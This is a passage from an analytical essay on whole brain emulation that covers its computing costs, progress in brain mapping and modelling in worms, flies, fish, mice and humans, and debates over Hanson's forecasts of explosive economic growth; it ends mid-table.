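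The rent on a chip also depends on what else people can do with it. If AI companies can earn more from each chip, they will bid up the rent, so an emulation's costs could stay high even as chips become cheaper to make. Even if the chips were free, running them would still be expensive. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so 20,000 would use 14 megawatts, which would cost about $1,100 an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

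Even so, the break-even calculation weakens Hanson's case less than it seems to, because Schons doesn't expect the first human emulation until the late 2040s. Break-even in 11 to 19 years would fall between 2037 and 2045, so the first emulation might already cost less than a skilled human. If AI stayed hard to build, high running costs could delay Hanson's economy without preventing it. Those costs matter most if emulation arrives early, probably because advanced AI made it possible.

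### How wrong could the cost estimate be?

The memo describes its ideas and most of its main text as human work, written with help from Anthropic's Claude. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed cost calculations and which the memo calls less polished. They contain at least one mistake. The central case counts the benefit of lower-precision arithmetic twice, first as fewer operations and then as faster chips. Correcting this raises the number of chips needed for arithmetic from 5,000 to about 10,000, but memory already requires 20,000, so the hourly cost doesn't change.

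Emulations could turn out to be much cheaper, depending on several larger uncertainties. One is how much detail a neuron model needs. According to the memo, a simple model, which treats each neuron as a single point, needs about a hundredth of the computing of a multi-compartment one. The simple model wouldn't reduce the memory needed for synapses, but it would let the same chips run the brain faster. At 25 times human speed, for example, $40,000 would buy 25 hours of thought at $1,600 an hour.

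Purpose-built hardware might also lower the cost. Much of an H100 is circuitry for multiplying large matrices, which a brain model can't use. A machine with more memory and less of that circuitry should be cheaper for this job. The memo's figures suggest that better memory alone would cut the cost only by about half in the central case, because arithmetic would then become the bottleneck. Designers would have to improve both to save more.

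The biggest saving could come from distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger model. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's abilities would take about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is the same as Hanson's figure and several hundred times lower than the memo's. If a distilled emulation could run on that, and its memory shrank as well, it might need only the 15 chips that cost $30 an hour, and it would then immediately undercut the $200 worker.

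Training it would require data from the full emulation. If researchers can record the activity inside each brain region, they may be able to train the regions separately and quickly. If they can only observe what the emulation says and does, they get far less information from each hour. One subjective year of running the emulation would cost $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed. A company that planned to sell a million copies could afford this, at $70 to $350 per copy.

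Fidelity is the harder problem. The author thinks distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could capture how her beliefs and memories would change over years. Observing those changes might require running the full emulation for years of subjective time, and a decade at five times human speed takes two calendar years. Someone would also have to live through that decade mainly to produce training data. A copy that slowly turned into someone else might still do the job, but it would be much less useful to anyone who wanted a trustworthy human.

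### Competing with AI instead of people

Even a cheap emulation would have to compete with AI. The memo estimates that the best AI models can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents at current prices. A person might take three hours, so an emulation would cost $120,000 at human speed or $24,000 at five times human speed. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or perhaps 200 copies of a much larger future model.

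The author admits that these comparisons are uneven. The price of a document is a poor guide to work that AI does badly, such as the research judgement that METR tested. An emulation of an excellent scientist might find customers for that work even at $8,000 an hour. But this compares today's AI with an emulation that may be decades away.

The cost gap could also disappear. A copy of a leading model that needs 8 to 16 chips costs $16 to $32 an hour, about the same as the best-case distilled emulation. The AI would still have an advantage, since one running model can serve many users at once. But the memo's prices alone don't rule out a close contest.

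Its stronger argument is that a brain is unlikely to be the cheapest way to do mental work. Evolution had to build it from living cells, and much of its activity has little to do with abstract thought. Engineers can remove whatever an AI doesn't need, while a faithful emulation has to reproduce nearly all of the brain's activity. If brains are also hard to redesign, as Hanson assumes, emulations would struggle to keep up as AI designs improve.

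### Copied workers who aren't people

Hanson's argument about wages also applies to AI. The lawyer in his example stops making copies once her income falls to the lowest she will accept, but an AI has no such minimum unless its builders give it one. Without a minimum, competition can push the price of the AI's work down to the cost of hardware and power, and no one has to search for people who will accept very low pay.

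Other parts of the argument change more if the workers are AI systems rather than emulations. Shulman's argument relied on finding people who would accept deletion and on tests to identify the loyal ones. AI developers instead try to train the motives they want, so the danger from a workforce of identical copies depends on how well that training works. Bostrom feared that competition would gradually remove consciousness from minds that began with it. If AI systems feel nothing, an economy run by them would lack consciousness from the start.

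Emulations that arrived later would join an economy that already had cheaper workers. At the memo's central price, running an emulation at human speed would cost about $350 million a year, and few emulations could earn that much. Some might find work where customers wanted a particular person, such as a famous singer. The rest would have to live on their investments, as Hanson expects humans to do.

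## How close science is to emulating a human brain

Hanson's economic scenario and Bostrom's takeover scenario both require a working emulation. As of the end of 2026, researchers have complete wiring maps for a worm and a fruit fly, but not for any mammal. They have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, though they had to guess most of the wiring. No model of any animal can yet learn and remember as the animal does.

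### The forecast from 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ranked brain models by their level of detail. The coarsest models treat whole regions as units, the middle ones represent individual neurons and synapses, and the finest follow single molecules. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that emulation would need a middle level of detail, with at least a network of spiking neurons and perhaps the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron or the chemistry inside it. If electrical detail was enough, Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulation to be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

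The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues gives the fullest account of what has happened since. The best recordings of living brains now capture about a hundred times as much data per second as in 2008. Mapping has also become much cheaper. The first worm map, finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval fish costs about $100. The field is small, with fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation.

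### Slicing a brain or swelling it

The gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. To follow the fibres and find the synapses, researchers want each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to be 10 to 20 nanometres across.

Electron microscopes can do this. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, manage at best about 200 million voxels a second. A mouse brain takes up about 500 cubic millimetres, which makes 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. One machine would therefore need

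5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years

and twenty machines would need four years. The same sum for a human brain gives about 190,000 machine-years. Even that may be optimistic, since Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade. The 2026 memo's figure of 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan must assume much faster instruments or a coarser scan.

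The alternative is to enlarge the brain tissue before imaging it, which is called expansion microscopy. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, so researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. If the tissue swells sixteenfold, details about 20 nanometres apart become visible under a standard microscope. Researchers have used a method called LICONN to do this with mouse cortex, imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain.

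That is slower than electron microscopy, but a single advanced electron microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, so a laboratory could buy many light microscopes instead. One faster light microscope has imaged a whole mouse brain in 24 hours, though far too coarsely to trace every connection. Expanded tissue can also take coloured labels for particular proteins, whereas an electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but little about its chemistry.

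| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | About 500 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ |
| Voxels at 10 nanometres | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Time on the fastest electron microscopes | 80 machine-years | 190,000 machine-years |
| Raw data at two bytes per voxel | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |

The raw image data from one human brain would fill about 15 per cent of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Compression has shrunk such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. The same compression would reduce the data for a whole brain to about 19 exabytes, which a few of the largest data centres could hold.

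Tracing the neurons has been a bigger obstacle than imaging them. A nerve fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each slice is 20 nanometres thick. Software that loses the fibre in a single image can cut a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour, and people then have to find and fix the mistake. This proofreading takes about 20 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours for a large neuron in the mouse cortex.

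In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to proofread. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons recalls finding the idea of emulation absurd at the time, but now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million. Two advances besides expansion microscopy explain the change. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a non-profit, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, so software can match two pieces of a neuron even if it can't trace the fibre between them.

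Dividing the Wellcome Trust's proofreading cost by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million for proofreading alone, so $100 million for the whole project looks low. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons puts a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions, which is more consistent with this range. Neither technique has yet been shown to work on a whole brain. E11 Bio tested its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a promising virus for carrying such labels through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. Schons estimates that a human connectome would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times the mouse figure.

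### What a scan of a dead brain leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how each one behaves. To learn this, researchers record neurons in living animals, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish's brain. In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons, or a little over 1 per cent, but measured each one only twice a second. Light scatters too much in brain tissue to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once with a single probe.

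Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will remain infeasible. To emulate one, researchers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. Some evidence suggests this can work, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex is a good guide to its strength. But researchers would have to learn most of the rules for making these inferences from small animals, and those rules might not hold for people.

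Once the data exist, the fast part of the brain's activity is fairly easy to model. One of the simplest models treats a neuron as a leaky store of electric charge:

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + RI

Here u is the neuron's voltage, u₀ is its resting voltage, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage drops back to rest. A computer needs as few as 4 to 40 operations to simulate one millisecond of such a neuron's activity. More detailed models add the separate flows of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, or divide the cell into compartments. Researchers can record a real neuron's voltage with an electrode and adjust any of these models to match the recording.

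A model that fits the recorded voltages may still be wrong, because different settings can produce the same voltages in one situation and different voltages in a new one. Researchers can rule out more wrong settings by stimulating particular neurons and watching how others respond.

Learning is much harder to model. Under one common rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weakens if it fires afterwards. But real synapses also respond to how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts. Lasting changes develop over hours or days, through chains of chemical reactions that are very hard to follow in living tissue. A scan doesn't reveal the rule a synapse follows either, since it shows the synapse at only one moment. Current whole-brain models generally leave out long-term learning.

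### From worms to people

The table compares the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover. The models are the most relevant examples, not the only ones.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Model | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons in a simulated body | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, but proofreading unfinished in 2025 | A simplified visual circuit in a simulated body and a robot | Holding position in moving water |
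| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of a male and a female brain | Over 127,000 neurons | Activity behind feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain, mostly not proofread | About 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex | Neurons' responses to moving patterns, but no behaviour |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent, with 104 cells proofread | 86 billion simplified neurons | Brain-scan signals and ratings of pictures |

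Critics of emulation often point out that nobody has a full working model of the worm, 40 years after the first map of its nervous system. One practical obstacle is that a crawling worm twists so much that software loses track of its neurons, so the recordings are short and incomplete.

But a map of the worm's wiring also turned out not to be enough to predict how its neurons affect one another. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, testing 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the map implied, because some chemical messengers travel outside the synapses. Simeon and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks could predict roughly the next 20 seconds of activity. By the team's scaling estimate, predicting about two minutes would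 take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) had more success with the fly. They gave every neuron a simple model like the one above, took the connections from the map, and adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a feeding neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. The model then predicted which neurons would respond to other tastes or to a touch on the antenna, and the effects of silencing particular cells. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent matched experiments on flies.

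This is good evidence that the wiring alone determines a lot of behaviour, at least for reflexes. The model is still far from a whole fly, because its neurons stay silent until stimulated, it has no body and it cannot learn. Whether it counts as a whole-brain model depends on the definition. It has about 91 per cent of the fly's neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues require 90 per cent in one version of their work and 95 per cent in another.

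### A simulation that moves like a fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, showed a similar model of 139,255 fly neurons controlling a simulated body. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits it with "91% behavior accuracy" but notes that it can't form a memory. The 91 per cent is almost certainly the result from Shiu's experiments, which didn't involve a body, so it doesn't measure how accurately the simulated fly moves. Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, owns shares in Eon.

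Lifelike movement is weak evidence of emulation. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) simulated a detailed fly body and trained an ordinary artificial neural network to copy the paths of real flies. The simulated fly walks, makes sharp turns in flight and follows winding trenches without using a map of a fly's brain.

An emulation of one fly would have to share that fly's habits. Even genetically identical flies differ in how often they turn left or right and in how strongly they prefer light, and these differences last for days. A male can remember that a female rejected him. A fair test would be to record a fly's habits, scan its brain, and see whether the copy turned the same way and learned the same lessons. Eon's demonstration did not test this.

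The data closest to what brain emulation needs comes from a larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and in his 2026 essay Schons expected the connectome to be finished that year. Other groups can already test their models by using ten seconds of the fish's recorded brain activity to predict the next thirty.

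### Eighty-six billion guesses

The 2024 simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai ran 86 billion neurons at about 1/120th of real time and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from a medical scan that divided one author's brain into cubes three millimetres across, each containing about two million neurons on average. They used the scan to estimate how strongly the cubes connect to one another, then filled in the individual connections statistically. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

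The model's activity matched brain-scan signals fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But the researchers had tuned it to those signals, and many different networks could probably produce the same averages. The experiment shows that computers can handle a network of this size, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can build the right one.

The Fudan team called its model a "digital twin". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) used the same phrase for a new project that will collect data over five years, and noted doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. According to Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a Slovenian news report, the Stanford model will learn from recordings of brain activity much as language models learn from text. Even if it predicted brain activity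 well, it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, not an emulation. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the phrase more strictly, for a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt, which neither project is close to producing.

### Does the missing chemistry matter?

The main objection in principle is that a map of neurons and synapses might omit something essential. Brains also use hormones, hundreds of small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, direct electrical links between cells, and support cells called glia. Neuropeptides affect feeding, sleep and aggression in flies, and the worm C. elegans has more than 300 of them. Researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the slower chemical signals. If emulation required the locations of hundreds of kinds of molecule, scanning would become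 much more expensive, because current methods can label only about 20 proteins in the same piece of tissue.

Zanichelli and colleagues reply that experiments can settle the question. They propose building very detailed models of small animals to find out which details a faithful model needs. The fly provides some early evidence. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) gave a network the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The network's simulated cells developed much the same direction preferences as the real ones, and the result depended heavily on having the right connections. An emulator may not have to simulate every molecule. If a synapse's strength and speed can be inferred from its proteins, the program can store those two numbers instead of simulating the proteins.

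This is a good answer for fast circuits such as vision and reflexes, where researchers have already predicted a lot from wiring. The worm result is a reason for caution, although worms seem to rely unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. The doubt is strongest for mood, motivation and lasting memory, which depend on slow chemistry and which a worker needs for a day's work. Success with a fly's feeding reflex is therefore only limited evidence that emulation could produce Hanson's contract lawyer.

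### When could it happen?

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, the first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. A human emulation in the late 2040s would cost tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten more years, and by Schons's estimate a human emulation could come as late as the end of the century.

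The human budget is hard to reconcile with Schons's own estimate of $100 billion for the connectome alone. It makes sense only if scanning becomes several times cheaper by the 2040s. That wouldn't be surprising given how costs have fallen since 1986, but a $100 billion connectome would already require scanning at little more than a dollar per neuron, about a hundredth of the recent cost for fish.

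Schons's optimistic dates are nearly the same as those in the 2008 roadmap, so the forecast has hardly slipped in 18 years. This counts slightly in its favour, but Schons thanks Sandberg for advice, so the two forecasts aren't independent. Sandberg's own median date is later than either.

The dates also depend on several successes in a row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accurate fly or fish emulation has a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time. If it does, a mouse has a 60 per cent chance of following on time, and if the mouse does too, a human has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of a human emulation by the late 2040s is then 21 per cent, even though each step has at least an even chance.

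Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps and tissue takes time to process. The 2026 memo's schedule of 7 to 20 months also allows for slow chemistry, but assumes AI that can do all the research. The disagreement is over how much of the coming decades would be spent waiting for experiments, and how much working out which ones to do.

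Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many people. But the memo's claim that these emulations couldn't learn is probably wrong, since Schons lists learning among the things any emulation must include. A generic brain that could learn would still matter to Hanson's argument, since somebody could teach it contract law once and then copy it, though it wouldn't start with a lawyer's training or anyone's memories. Anyone who wants emulations because they trust a particular person would have to wait longer, and Schons gives no date for that.

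## Whether the economy would double in weeks or months

Hanson has made two independent arguments that cheap emulations would make the economy grow much faster. One adds copied workers to a standard economic model and gives a doubling time of about 18 months. The other extends a pattern in economic history and gives a doubling time of a few weeks.

### Copied workers in a standard growth model

The model comes from Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It begins with an equation for what an economy produces:

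Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

- Y is output per year.
- A is the general level of technology.
- L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education.
- α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, then 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent.

The model defines labour as L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can replace them, including emulations. Machine workers and ordinary computers share one price, which falls steadily. At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so U is zero and the workforce grows only as fast as the human population. Once machine workers become worth buying, investors buy them until an additional one earns no more than an additional ordinary computer. From then on labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, which also lowers pay.

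Let g, a and h be the yearly growth rates of output, general technology and the human population, and let p be the rate at which computer prices fall. In steady growth, Hanson's formula gives

before machines replace labour: g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Human population growth drops out of the second line, and falling computer prices take over the weight that labour used to have.

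Hanson's example sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and technology by 1 per cent, while computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.347. Then

before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 4.3 per cent a year, doubling in 16 years

after: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 45 per cent a year, doubling in 18 months

The doubling time depends heavily on a few of these numbers. Hanson calculated the last two rows of the table below, and the other changes follow from his formula.

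| Change to the example | Growth after machines replace labour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% a year | 18 months |
| Computer prices halve every five years | 21% | 3.4 years |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |
| General technology stops improving | 41% | 20 months |
| Some jobs stay human-only, with an exponent of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| All three exponents are 20 per cent larger, with technology growth lowered to fit past growth | About 150% | Under 6 months |

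Falling computer prices account for nine-tenths of the growth in the main example. If they stop falling, the economy grows no faster than it did before, even though factories can now make workers. For emulations, it may be better to assume that prices halve every five years, since their main cost is memory.

General technology matters much less. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity tends to rise by roughly equal steps instead of compounding, so its growth rate should shrink over time. Even if that rate fell to zero, Hanson's figure of 45 per cent would drop only to 41 per cent, as long as computers kept improving at the old rate.

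The exponents in the main example add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. This is cautious, because economists often assume that doubling all the inputs doubles output. As the total approaches 1, the denominator of the second formula approaches zero and growth rises sharply. For the economy to double every month this way, the total would have to be about 0.985, assuming the exponents stay in proportion and the model still matches past growth.

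Hanson also assumes that capital never wears out and that investors can build any amount of it instantly. Adding a constant rate of wear or a fixed building delay would make the economy poorer at any given date and slow the transition, but growth would still settle at 45 per cent because the formula wouldn't change. He leaves out new kinds of jobs, and in the main version of his model technology improves at the same speed however large the economy gets.

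In another version of Hanson's model, technology improves with experience. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 in this version cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth never settles at a steady rate. Hanson takes this as a sign that his main estimate is conservative. This sensitivity is also a reason not to use that version for forecasting, since nobody can measure such exponents to three decimal places.

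### Two jumps in two million years

The shorter doubling times come from Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. He took 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them worked out from population, and fitted a curve made of three "growth modes". In each mode the economy doubles at a steady pace until a faster one takes over:

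- hunting, with a doubling time of 224,000 years
- farming, 909 years
- industry, 6.3 years

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 145 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson adds a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the growth mode before hunting. If the next jump in growth rate is as large as one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

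The estimate he calls "remarkably precise" rests on three numbers that happen to be close together, and only two of them describe jumps in an economy's growth.

The estimate also depends on which curve is fitted to the history. Hanson prefers a three-mode curve, which gives the estimate in weeks. He also fitted a curve that adds four steady growth processes together, and it fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. This four-part curve implies a next doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past jump in growth repeats. When Hanson refitted both curves using only data up to 1900, the four-part curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the three-mode curve predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. In the three-mode curve's favour, its estimate of the industrial doubling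 time hardly changed between the two fits.

Growth between 2000 and 2019 also tests the three-mode curve, which implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold. Output only doubled, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time that the fitted curve approaches as the industrial mode takes over completely.

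Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, starts instead from the observed doubling time of fifteen years. It says that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, like the last two, would shorten that to between a week and a month. But dividing fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months, so the published range fits the 6.3-year figure better.

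### The date that passed

Hanson's paper on machine intelligence cites an early version of this projection, whose median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years "around 2025". That would be growth of 41 to 100 per cent a year. The world economy has lately grown by roughly 3 per cent a year.

This doesn't refute the forecast, because a median leaves half the probability for later dates, and Hanson said the uncertainty was large. But his other dates from 1998 show that the method leaves the timing very uncertain. In June he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might shift within 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. The same month he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which looks at the supply and demand for investment and puts the fast mode about a century and a half away. In a later abstract of the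 growth-modes paper, he wrote only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time in days.

The early data are also poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series relies on the same estimates. But bad data may matter less than the small number of jumps. If the farming economy doubled every 2,000 years instead of every 909, the projection would only widen to between one and three weeks. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he sees little evidence that this continued an older trend, so he sees less reason to expect another acceleration.

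Roodman objects to the growth modes for other reasons. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, he points out that Hanson extrapolates from very few cases, offers no formal test of the fit, and has no simple theory of why growth should come in steps. His own model has no steps. It makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling then takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink at this rate, their sum is finite, so output becomes infinite in a finite time. The median estimate of the date is 2047.

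Roodman reads his curve's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could grow enormously or collapse, not as a literal forecast. The curve also implies growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019, well above the actual rate. A similar model published in 1960 predicted that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that smooth acceleration explains the years since 1500 much better than three steady growth modes do, and with fewer adjustable parameters. Roodman grants that growth may still come in episodes, since the economy in 1820 was somewhat larger than his model predicts. Neither approach includes emulations. At most, the history makes a large acceleration seem less strange, and a separate argument has to explain what would cause it.

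### Factories that make workers

In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson says factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. He thinks the economy could double every month or so if factories could also make the workers to use that capital.

Economists call this an AK model, because output is simply Y = AK, where A now means the yearly output from each unit of capital. If people reinvest a fraction s of output and capital wears out at a rate δ, growth is

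g = sA − δ

Today's figures give a rough check. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, reinvestment of 20 per cent of output and depreciation of 5 per cent a year. Output per unit of capital, A, is then 0.4, and growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If all output were reinvested and there were always enough workers, growth would be 35 per cent a year and the economy would double in about two years. Doubling every month would require capital to produce more than eight times its own value each year, about twenty times as much as now.

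Emulated workers could close part of that gap. A factory that now runs 40 hours a week could run all 168, which would multiply its output by about four. An emulation economy would also need fewer houses and roads, which are a large part of today's capital and don't produce more capital. The remaining factor of about five would have to come from better machines and an economy made up mostly of its fastest-growing industries. This may be possible, but Hanson's post gives no figures for particular industries, and a factory that produces goods worth as much as itself every month still buys most of its parts from elsewhere.

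His IEEE Spectrum article makes a more modest claim about this step, that producing workers as fast as the economy needs them could easily double or quadruple growth rates. This would cut a fifteen-year doubling time to between four and eight years. He attributes the rest of the acceleration to falling computer prices and to a larger economy spending more on improving computers.

### Work that nobody can hurry

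Bryan Caplan objected in a June 2016 post on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many "political, economic, technological, and social bottlenecks". Yudkowsky asked in the comments what Caplan knew about molecular nanotechnology that ruled it out, and which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year.

Caplan doesn't name one, and "never" is a strong claim. The chip projection in the memo on emulation costs implies that at least one industry can more than double in a year. But that industry is small and draws power, materials and skilled people from the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky's reply shows at most that yearly doubling may be physically possible, which isn't a reason to expect it.

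Jones and Tonetti give the objection a precise form. They treat production as a chain of tasks, each of them essential, so that the scarcest task limits the total. How well more of one task can make up for less of another depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Hanson's equation sets it at 1, which means that enough of one input can make up for a shortage of any other. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output grows by a factor of

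(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinite free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which is about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. Charles Jones makes the same point about computers in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop machine has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but this has not made its owner 100 million times as productive.

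The two values of σ lead to very different growth. In Hanson's example, keeping a few jobs for humans, with a weight of 0.05, lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 27. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks, automating the rest raises output about 3.6-fold, which is less than two doublings. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work.

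But the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to hold growth back are ones that only people do well, such as calming a patient with dementia or rewiring an old building. An emulated nurse or electrician with a good robot body could do them. Emulations also wouldn't take over the economy one task at a time, because a copy can do more or less whatever the original could. Hanson compares human jobs to land that a rising sea of machines gradually covers, and the arrival of emulations to the moment when the water reaches a wide plateau.

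The remaining bottlenecks would be processes that no worker can speed up, such as concrete setting, crops growing or a court hearing an appeal. How much they matter depends on what the emulation economy makes. It needs power stations and chip factories, but it could grow a long way without more wheat.

### Which forecasts about AI apply to emulations

Only some of the recent growth economics on AI applies to brain emulations. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the field and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. This supports Hanson's order of events, since copied workers would automate production from the start.

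Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if capital can eventually do every task, because their model then also becomes an AK economy. In their model, incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, but growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if automation follows the broader pattern of American business. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic", so the dates deserve less weight than the mechanism. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises them for assuming that automation comes too late. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in their fastest scenario. Even at 30 per cent, the economy would double in about two and a half years, a pace closer to Hanson's growth model than to his growth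 modes.

Other work finds that bottlenecks can be overcome. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy where production needs both machines and people at any given moment, but accumulating data and capital keep enlarging the set of tasks that machines can do. Output can then become infinite in finite time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth explodes if two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns: advances in each field of research help the others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of everything else makes growth explode within six years.

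Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, 65 per cent for better chip designs alone, and 80 per cent for making more chips. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supports slower growth. It finds that if even one essential physical task is beyond any machine, people keep some essential work, however much computing there is.

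| Result from work on AI | Does it carry over to emulations? |
|---|---|
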